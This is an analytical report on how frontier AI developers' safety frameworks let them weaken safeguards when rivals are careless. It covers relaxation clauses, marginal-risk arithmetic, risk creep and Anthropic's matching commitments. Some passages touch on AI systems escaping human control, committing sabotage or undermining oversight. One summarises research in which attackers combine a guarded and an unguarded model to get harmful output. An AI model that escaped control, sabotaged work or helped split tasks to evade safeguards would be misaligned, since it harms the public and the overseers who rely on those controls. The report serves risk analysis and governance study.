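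It also changed the comparison it uses for security levels, which set how well it must protect a model's weights against theft. In February 2025, it could adjust the recommended level if its model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From September, the other models only needed to have weaker security. The earlier test required some sign that such models were harmless, although the absence of proven harm is weak evidence of safety. The newer test is based on how well other companies protect their models, so it can be met even if those models are dangerous.

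Both comparisons survive in the version of April 2026, but they do not apply to every danger:

| Danger | Do rivals count when Google DeepMind judges its safeguards for use of the model? | Do rivals count when it judges its security against theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up or automates AI research | No | Yes |
| AI with the stealth and awareness to undermine human control | No | Yes |

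This division makes some sense, because a rival's carelessness weakens protection against misuse much more than protection against loss of control. Security is harder to classify because a thief, like someone seeking to misuse a model, can choose the easiest target, but a second stolen model may give a second group the same abilities.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, based on a scale by RAND. Models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks should have Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Models that substantially accelerate AI development should have Level 3. Models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams should have Level 4, though Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must adopt this level.

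Google DeepMind can accept less than the recommended security level in two ways that involve rivals. It can treat its security as adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. It can also adjust the recommendation itself if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. For example, if a rival protected a comparable cyber model only at Level 2, Google DeepMind could judge Level 2 adequate for its own. It needs only to match the rival, whereas OpenAI would have to stay above it. Google DeepMind expects that its security may often exceed the recommendations.

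The framework leaves the decision to release a model to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify further. A review of the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, but it does not promise to announce when a comparison with a rival has led it to accept weaker safeguards.

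### Rivals in the baseline: Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

A developer can get a similar result without a clause about lowering safeguards. It can define a model as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from competitors' models. If a competitor then releases a powerful model, the developer's own model may never meet that definition, and the strongest safeguards may never be required.

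Williams and colleagues found this indirect form in the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025:

- **Meta** set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".
- **Microsoft** considered how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, and explicitly included open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
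- **Amazon** asked whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It did not mention rival models, but they could count as existing tools.

If Meta and a competitor both used Meta's definition, each could conclude that its model fell short of the critical threshold because the other's existed. Suppose they release equally dangerous models in the same week, and either model would be enough to carry out an attack. The attack could then happen without Meta's model, so Meta's model would not meet the definition. The competitor's model would not meet it either, for the same reason. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test, and Meta may not read its definition this literally.

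The indirect form is also harder for outsiders to detect. To use its clause, OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering a requirement, whereas a company with a moving baseline can report that its model is below the threshold without lowering any requirement. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For instance, the weapons threshold in Anthropic's May 2025 policy compared a model with the online resources of 2023, so a competitor's release could not change whether a model crossed it. The comparison with rivals came only after that step, through the footnote.

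Williams and colleagues also surveyed xAI's framework but did not list it among the six that make such a comparison. They counted "at least six", so xAI's text could still contain an indirect reference.

### The clauses compared

| Developer and period | Trigger | Proof | Limit on added risk | Floor | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | No meaningful increase in overall risk of severe harm | More protective than the rival | Public acknowledgement, with information showing that the floor holds |
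| Anthropic, from September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Not spelled out | Not spelled out, but AI must help with the defence | Not spelled out | Consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Not spelled out | Assumed to be small | None | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
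| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | None | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026, misuse safeguards | A similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards | None | Added likelihood of harm must be acceptable | None | No duty to announce the comparison |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026, security | Similar models have equal or weaker security | None | None | Match the others, unless it adjusts the recommended level | No duty to announce the comparison |
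| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophic scenario could occur without Meta's model | Not spelled out | Part of the threshold | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Not spelled out | Part of the threshold | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Not spelled out | Part of the threshold | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
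| xAI, 2025 | No comparison identified by Williams and colleagues | – | – | – | – |

Only OpenAI's clause has an entry in all five columns, so it is the strictest as written. Its strictness in practice would depend on what words such as "comparable" and "meaningfully" mean.

### A worked case under OpenAI's clause

Imagine that OpenAI sells a model with High capability in biology. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors conversations, and gives detailed laboratory help only to researchers whose identity it has verified. A rival then releases a model that gives similar help to anyone. OpenAI starts to lose customers who dislike the identity checks, and it considers dropping them. It would have to make at least six judgements:

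1. **Is the rival's model High?** OpenAI runs its automated biology tests, and the model scores above the warning level. For its own models OpenAI treats such a score as one piece of evidence in a "holistic judgment", and it tests a version that almost never refuses. It probably cannot get such a version of a rival's closed model. It has to judge whether the model could really help a novice make a weapon or only sounds as if it could.
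2. **Are the rival's safeguards comparable?** The model seldom refuses, but the rival says that it monitors users and bans the dangerous ones. OpenAI cannot see how well this works, and has to judge whether monitoring after the fact is comparable to checking identities beforehand.
3. **Is the confirmation rigorous?** The automated tests take a few days. A laboratory study with human volunteers would take months, during which OpenAI would go on losing customers. It has to judge when it knows enough.
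4. **Is the added risk meaningful?** Suppose OpenAI's analysts think the rival's release has raised the expected number of severe attacks from two a century to six, and that dropping the identity checks would make it 6.3.
5. **Is OpenAI still more protective?** It would keep its refusals and monitoring, so the answer looks like yes. If the rival verified identities but never refused anything, OpenAI would have to compare two different kinds of protection without a common scale.
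6. **What should it publish?** It could publish a full report or a paragraph in the document that accompanies its next model. The clause would permit either, provided that OpenAI admits the change and supports its claim to be more protective.

The fourth judgement is perhaps the hardest, because the same decision can look negligible or serious depending on how the analysts present it. An increase of 0.3 attacks a century is 5 percent of the new total of six, but 15 percent of the old total of two. If each attack killed or gravely injured 10,000 people, the increase would mean an average of 30 more victims a year. OpenAI's share also appears smaller the more dangerous the rival has made the world.

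The analysts' figures would also be very uncertain. If they estimated 6.3, the true value could easily be 6.1 or 8, and the company would have a commercial reason to prefer the lower number. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that competition can make both errors worse.

If the chief executive approves the change and the rival introduces strict identity checks six months later, the reason for the change no longer applies. But the clause sets no expiry date and does not oblige OpenAI to restore what it removed. The condition that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's might force it to restore them, if that condition applies continuously. OpenAI does not specify whether the condition applies continuously or only on the day of the change.

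### The criticism of April 2025 and OpenAI's reasons

Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported the criticism and cited a statement by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The timing probably did not help OpenAI, which had just stopped treating persuasion as a risk category under the framework. The Decoder noted that the update followed reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

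OpenAI gives two reasons for the clause. First, a rival that released a dangerous system without proper safeguards could raise the baseline risk for everyone, which would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Second, OpenAI describes the section as a way of "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry", presumably because it promises to stay ahead of the rival on safeguards and to say publicly what it is doing.

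OpenAI's clause does not mention the time and money that safeguards take, though saving them is the most obvious reason to use it. If a safeguard took no time or money, OpenAI would have little reason to remove it merely because it had become less effective. Williams and colleagues found that no company's framework gives competitive disadvantage as a reason to lower safeguards. They add that strong safety can also be an advantage, since it may attract customers, partners and staff.

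A reasonable defence of the clause is that it restrains OpenAI more than having no clause would. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and the company could rewrite it at any time. If the company expects a reckless rival to put it under pressure to relax its safeguards, it may be better to set conditions in advance than to improvise them during a commercial crisis. Employees and journalists could then compare the company's conduct with a published text.

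The defence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could still rewrite the framework if the clause's conditions proved inconvenient. The clause also lets the company describe lowering its safeguards as a response to the "risk landscape" instead of a broken promise. Whether that makes lowering them more likely depends on how much a company fears being accused of breaking its word.

Other industries also compare risks, but generally to keep standards up. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The analogy fits accidents and loss of control much better than misuse, because an AI model without safeguards can make another company's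 refusals less useful, whereas one airline's crashes do not make another airline's precautions less useful.

### Whether anyone has used such a clause

Williams and colleagues report no case of a developer formally invoking a relaxation clause, though they discuss what companies could do under the clauses. Their survey appeared six months after OpenAI's clause and a year after Anthropic's broader one.

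Anthropic's later account also suggests that it made little use of its clause. In its current policy, Anthropic describes the old one as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", overlooking the footnote that allowed it to consider what other developers did. Anthropic would probably have remembered the footnote if it had relied on it. Zhu found that developers have instead weakened many commitments by rewriting the text.

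Legal risk may be one reason not to invoke a clause openly. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that recognises a danger and takes precautions, then weakens them because of a competitor, will find it hard to argue in court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. The public acknowledgement required of OpenAI would give the injured party's lawyers a dated admission. The duty to disclose may therefore discourage OpenAI from using the clause, but it also gives the company a reason to prefer lowering its safeguards in a way that involves no announcement.

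Because such routes exist, the lack of a known case means different things for different companies. OpenAI has promised to make any use of its clause public, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it has not formally used the clause. Silence is much weaker evidence about the "baseline risk" that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs, Google DeepMind's comparisons with other public models, or the baselines at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In all of these, a rival's weak safeguards could already have changed a decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

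## Whether total risk stays the same when a second developer relaxes

Developers defend relaxation clauses on the ground that a careful company achieves little once a careless one has released a dangerous model. The argument has four steps:

1. A rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards.
2. People who want to do harm can use the rival's model.
3. The developer's own safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
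4. Removing those safeguards would add little to the total risk.

Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, since a company may ask why it should pay for safeguards that do not make the world appreciably safer. Most of the argument depends on step 2, which assumes that the danger comes from people who choose among models. That is true of misuse, but not of an AI system that escapes from its developer or a user who gets bad medical advice from whichever chatbot is already on their phone.

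### Misuse

Even if the two models are equally capable, the risk of misuse stays the same only under three conditions, according to Williams and colleagues.

Total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the model that is already weakly guarded. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, so someone planning an attack may use a famous model instead of the most helpful one. If the famous model's developer then lowers its safeguards, that person gets help they would otherwise have missed.

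Attackers must also be able to switch models easily. Switching is usually easy, but a person who has only used a chatbot on a website may lack the hardware or skill to run a downloaded model. Williams and colleagues call both conditions questionable.

They think the third condition, that using both models gives an attacker nothing that one model alone would not, is unlikely to hold. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired frontier models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that mostly complied. One task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded in at most about 3 percent of attempts alone, but together they succeeded in 43 percent. Claude's safeguards stayed in place throughout, because it only did work that looked harmless. The gains varied a lot between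 pairs, and Mixtral, another open model, succeeded about 25 percent of the time alone and only 31 percent with Claude. One language model wrote the tasks and another graded the answers, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

These models are now old, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that a well-guarded frontier model can still be used to make an open model more dangerous, closing about 40 percent of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

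Both results are reasons not to judge models one at a time, and Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly well-behaved model could add a large marginal risk. But neither result shows how much danger a developer adds by removing its safeguards. They also slightly strengthen the case for relaxation, because if attackers can get useful help from a guarded model, its safeguards were preventing less harm than the developer thought.

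### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether attackers know about the rival's model and can switch to it. Suppose that a share *s* of attackers can use the unsafe model, and that each of them succeeds with probability *p*. The rest use the developer's guarded model and succeed with a lower probability *q*. The average chance of success is:

*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*

If the developer removes its safeguards, and its model is otherwise as capable as the rival's, every attacker succeeds with probability *p*. The average then rises by:

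*p* − [*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*] = (1 − *s*)(*p* − *q*)

Let *s* be 80 percent, *p* 1 percent and *q* 0.1 percent. The average is 0.82 percent before the change and 1 percent after it. Removing the safeguards adds 0.18 percentage points, which is about 22 percent of the earlier risk. The result is very sensitive to *s*:

| Attackers who can use the unsafe model | Average success before | Average success after | Increase in risk |
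|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55% | 1% | 82% |
| 80% | 0.82% | 1% | 22% |
| 95% | 0.955% | 1% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.991% | 1% | 1% |

With these figures, a developer that considers a 5 percent increase negligible can relax only if about 95 percent of attackers already have access to the rival's model.

By the same figures, the developer's safeguards would prevent nine out of ten successful attacks if no unsafe model existed, but they prevent fewer than two out of ten when the rival's model is available. OpenAI is therefore right that a careless rival limits what its safeguards can achieve, though they still prevent some attacks.

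OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, so it would not remove its safeguards completely. If a partial relaxation raised *q* only to 0.5 percent, average success would be 0.9 percent, about 10 percent higher than before.

Other changes to the example make relaxing look worse. Two models can both exceed a capability threshold and still differ greatly in capability. If the developer's own model, once unguarded, gave attackers a 1.5 percent chance of success, they would all have reason to switch to it, and the risk would rise by 83 percent. Attackers might also combine the models. If those with access to both unguarded models succeeded 1.2 percent of the time, the average success rate would reach 1.16 percent, 41 percent above the starting point.

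Percentage increases can mislead when the starting risk is very small or very large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. In the example, an increase of 0.18 percentage points means about two more successful attacks in every 1,000 attempts. The developer saves the cost of the safeguards, but other people suffer the attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, in which companies have too little reason to prevent harm to third parties.

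### Loss of control

Suppose two developers each run an AI system with a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, and the two chances are independent. The chance that both systems stay under control is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent, so the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent, almost double the risk from one system. With five such systems, it would be 4.9 percent. The second developer's carelessness therefore adds almost as much risk as it would if the first developer were not careless.

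The two chances may not be independent, since developers train their models in similar ways and may introduce the same flaw. A shared flaw would lower the chance of at least one escape from 1.99 percent to as little as 1 percent, if the systems always failed together. But it would make a double escape much more likely than the 0.01 percent that independence implies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurers could cover AI, treats interaction between systems as a separate source of accumulating losses. Williams and colleagues give an extreme example, in which escaped systems exchange code and strategies and become even harder to control.

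The argument for relaxing does work if disaster is already close to certain. In a reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, a commenter worked through a case in which total risk was already 86.4 percent and a third developer added only 2.88 percentage points. A company can hardly make this argument while telling the public that the risk is low.

It is also unclear what baseline a developer would compare the risk with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk without language models, estimated largely from historical records and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. This method is hard to apply to loss of control, because there is no earlier rate of AI systems escaping from their developers.

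OpenAI's clause could be a problem here because OpenAI treats cyber capability as one area. Before releasing a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users. If it uses the model widely inside the company, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. A rival's unguarded cyber model may be a reason to relax the safeguards against malicious users, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own model easier to control. The clause has the same trigger for both kinds of safeguard, so OpenAI would have to rely on its condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind is more careful, since it ignores rivals when it judges its safeguards for using models that could undermine human control.

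### Accidents

Accidents are harms that a model causes by behaving in ways its developer did not intend, such as giving dangerous health advice or assisting a suicide attempt. They tend to increase as more people use the model.

Suppose two companies have 10 million users each. In a year, a chatbot with good safeguards seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, and a chatbot without them harms 5 in 100,000. If one company is careless and the other is careful, their chatbots harm 500 and 100 people, or 600 in total. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards too, the total rises to 1,000. The total would stay the same only if relaxing exposed nobody new, perhaps because the careful company's users were already using the careless chatbot just as much.

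Most harms of this kind fall outside the three areas that OpenAI tracks, so OpenAI's clause does not apply to them. But the example shows why a developer should not apply the argument about misuse to its products in general. Williams and colleagues add that structural risks, such as AI weakening the institutions people rely on, might also grow as companies deploy more risky models.

### How small increases add up

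Several companies can each make a defensible decision and together raise the total risk substantially. If ten decisions in a row each increase it by 5 percent, the total rises by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The increases compound because each company measures its 5 percent against a total that earlier companies have already raised.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The forum is an industry body whose members then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the warning comes from companies that use the method.

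Risk creep occurs only if each new model offers attackers a little more than the last. If companies relax their safeguards on equally capable models, average success in the worked example cannot exceed 1 percent, however many companies do so, unless attackers gain something by combining models. Risk creep is a realistic worry while capabilities are rising, because a company that compares its new model with the best unguarded one then available may find only a small difference each time.

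*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. It especially criticizes developers that would justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, and calls this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

Standards can also fall suddenly, because if several developers have similar clauses, a single careless release may allow all of them to relax at once. They could relax even before that release if they also counted the models they expect from competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

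A limit on total risk, measured from a fixed starting point, would keep small increases from compounding indefinitely. If companies agreed on a limit of 20 percent above today's level, the fourth increase of 5 percent would exceed it, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22. Current frameworks are not precise enough for outsiders to enforce such a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on whether they define the risk they will accept in terms that outsiders can verify, and each scored below 25 percent. Google DeepMind lost marks for letting comparisons with competitors justify a release.

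### How the baseline changes the verdict

A developer's choice of baseline can decide whether it notices risk creep at all. Williams and colleagues list four kinds of baseline: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. In the following invented case, a new model scores 65 percent on a test of dangerous laboratory knowledge:

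| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Difference | What the developer might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50% | +15 points | The model knows more than the experts |
| Best model of 2023 | 20% | +45 points | The danger has grown a great deal |
| Its own previous model | 62% | +3 points | Little has changed |
| A rival's current model | 66% | −1 point | The model adds nothing |

All four subtractions are correct. The comparison with the previous model is useful for deciding whether an update needs new safety tests. But only the comparison with 2023 shows how much the danger has grown since then, so a company that reports only the last two rows could leave readers thinking that little has changed.

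Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline without modern AI systems "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous existing models "post-AI". They warn that with a post-AI baseline, every model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, and recommend that developers always do so. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes too high, which a developer cannot do if it only tracks the risk it adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes developers' use of baselines as inconsistent.

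A fixed baseline also has problems. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without common standards. These are disadvantages for the developer, and they do not make the danger any smaller. The forum also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for example, attacks might become more common even if AI had not improved, and a developer comparing risk with 2023 could wrongly blame its new model.

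The forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop a company from falling below its competitors, but the more careful companies could still drop to the level of the least careful. A careless newcomer could also lower the baseline for all.

### Where the argument holds

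The case for relaxing is strongest after somebody has released the weights of a dangerous model. Copies are then available to anyone and can't be recalled, so the share of attackers who can use the model is likely to be high and stay high. But a company that sells access to a closed model could improve its safeguards next month, which would remove the reason for relaxing.

Open weights also make the comparison easier, because a developer can run the other model itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company did this before releasing its own open-weight models. OpenAI first retrained the larger model as an attacker might, and concluded that it still did not reach High capability in either biology and chemistry or cyberattacks. It then ran its biology tests on other open models, and judged it unlikely that the release would significantly advance what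 open models could do.

This was a relatively safe use of the method, because OpenAI compared its model with rivals only after finding that the model was below a fixed threshold. But the companion study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), acknowledges that the release may have added some new biological capability. It also warns that even small open models may eventually reach the High level. If a competitor released such a model first, OpenAI might be tempted to justify a similar release by comparison alone, which could lead to the creep that critics fear.

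A developer at the frontier can use the argument only if the open model is about as capable as its own. As long as its closed model is stronger, attackers could use it to do things they can't do with the open model, and its safeguards help prevent that. The gap in capability may be shrinking. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its capability gap with the United States.

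The case for relaxing is perhaps clearest for protection against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download. Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice as allowing developers to compare their models with open ones when deciding on security against theft, but they find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

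### Comparisons with aviation and asbestos

Biosecurity is one of the few fields where people sometimes reason similarly. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low, while work with a new pathogen would be harder to justify. But Williams and colleagues note that these laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight, unlike frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a comparison with aviation that suggests a different approach. It explains that aviation regulators set specific acceptable levels of risk, such as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those levels stay the same even if a competitor's aircraft crash.

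The forum thinks such limits are much harder to set for AI, because there is little historical data and models may fail in new ways. This is a fair objection, and comparing two models' test scores is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But OpenAI's clause involves the same difficulty, because the company must judge whether relaxing would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

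Williams and colleagues also draw a comparison with liability for asbestos. They imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the mining companies protects the worker. Each can argue that its failure made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would have caused the disease anyway. If courts accepted this defence from all five, no company would be liable.

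Some jurisdictions therefore hold each company liable, even though no single company could have prevented the disease. They set aside the usual "but-for" test, under which a defendant is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Williams and colleagues think similar liability could apply to AI companies when several models contribute to one person's injury, as with sexual images made without consent, though they do not offer a full legal analysis. Meta's 2025 definition of a critical model resembles a but-for test, so a developer could follow a framework like Meta's and still be liable in a court that sets that test aside.

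## Anthropic's promises that depend on what rivals do

A relaxation clause starts from a full set of safeguards and lets the developer remove some if a rival is careless. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead made a smaller set of promises that it intends to keep whatever rivals do, and added **matching commitments**, which are promises of safety or delay that apply only if rivals meet a stated condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

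### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that the company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This implied that Anthropic would pause training or hold back a release if a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The footnote about careless competitors allowed the company to make an exception, but few readers seem to have noticed it.

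Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the work on the new version. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily think the company had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

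Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

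Karnofsky also gives a reason that depends less on rivals. People understood the higher levels of the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the capabilities that would trigger those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would have triggered those consequences, so the policy put pressure on the staff who assessed the risk. A company with no close competitors might feel the same pressure, since it too would be reluctant to announce a finding that could stop its work for years.

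### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take itself and the measures it thinks every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
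|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and send policy proposals to officials | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
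| AI systems in high-stakes settings that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Describe their abilities, behaviour and monitoring in regular reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, above all AI research | Ambitious security projects, complete records of AI development, alignment tests and better attacks on its own filters | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders (even the chief executive) and the AI systems themselves |

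Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its own recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage. It makes no such forecast for new weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. Its plan therefore falls furthest short of its recommendation on the risks it considers most dangerous.

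Some entries in the middle column are also weaker commitments than they appear. Anthropic took several of them from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". In a GovAI assessment that gives their own views rather than the research centre's, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved Level 4 security, which would protect model weights against state-level thieves, from its own obligations to the recommendations. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, for example by setting a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

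### What makes a model "highly capable"

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider that threshold met in either of two ways:

- **Replacement:** its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

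For the acceleration test, Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to produce further acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would mean multiplying it by about 81 in one year.

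This is a high threshold for a promise to delay. A model could give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon and still fall far below it. Anthropic would then have to apply its ASL-3 protections, but its matching commitments would not require it to delay.

### The three scenarios

Anthropic sets out its matching commitments in Appendix A of the policy, as three scenarios.

**Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

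**Competitors with strong safety measures.** This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and will delay its own highly capable models until it does.

Anthropic's "general upleveling" promise applies if there is strong evidence that a single competitor's safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own, and if Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. The model need not be highly capable. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to reach the same standard, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

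The cases in which Anthropic promises a delay become easier to see when they stand next to those in which it does not:

| Anthropic's model | Situation among competitors | Promise | Delay promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable, or about to exist | Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one | Make a strong safety argument | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Highly capable, or about to exist | Anthropic may be ahead, but the evidence is unclear | None | No |
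| Highly capable | Strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it matches them |
| Highly capable | Every relevant competitor may be able to, but the evidence is weak | None | No |
| Highly capable | At least one relevant competitor cannot make the argument | None | No |
| Any | A competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
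| Any | A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic more | None | No |
| Not highly capable | Any situation without a better safeguard to copy | None | No |

One careless competitor at the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from any promised delay. Suppose four rivals are close, and each has a 70 percent chance of having a strong safety argument that Anthropic can confirm. If the chances are independent, all four will meet the condition only about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Even if each has a 90 percent chance, all four will meet it only about 66 percent of the time.

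Anthropic is also released from its promise to delay when the evidence is unclear. Competitors keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret, so Anthropic may often be unable to tell which scenario applies, and it acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgement without that information. Anthropic could instead have promised to delay unless it had strong evidence that a rival was careless. Karnofsky rejects a similar idea, a promise to pause without affirmative evidence about competitors, because it could commit Anthropic to a very costly step that nobody thinks is good for the company or the world.

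The lead scenario also has a weakness. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in January, has clear evidence that no rival will have one for a year, and delays because its safety argument is incomplete. In June, a rival with poor safeguards makes a breakthrough that puts it only two months behind. Anthropic no longer has the lead that required it to delay, and the other scenario doesn't apply because the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic could then release the model with its safety argument still incomplete. The promise would still have allowed five months of safety work that a company moving as fast as possible might have skipped.

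Anthropic does not define "soon", "imminently" or "significant lead". A company that wants to go ahead could decide that a four-month lead is not significant, and an outsider would find it difficult to prove otherwise.

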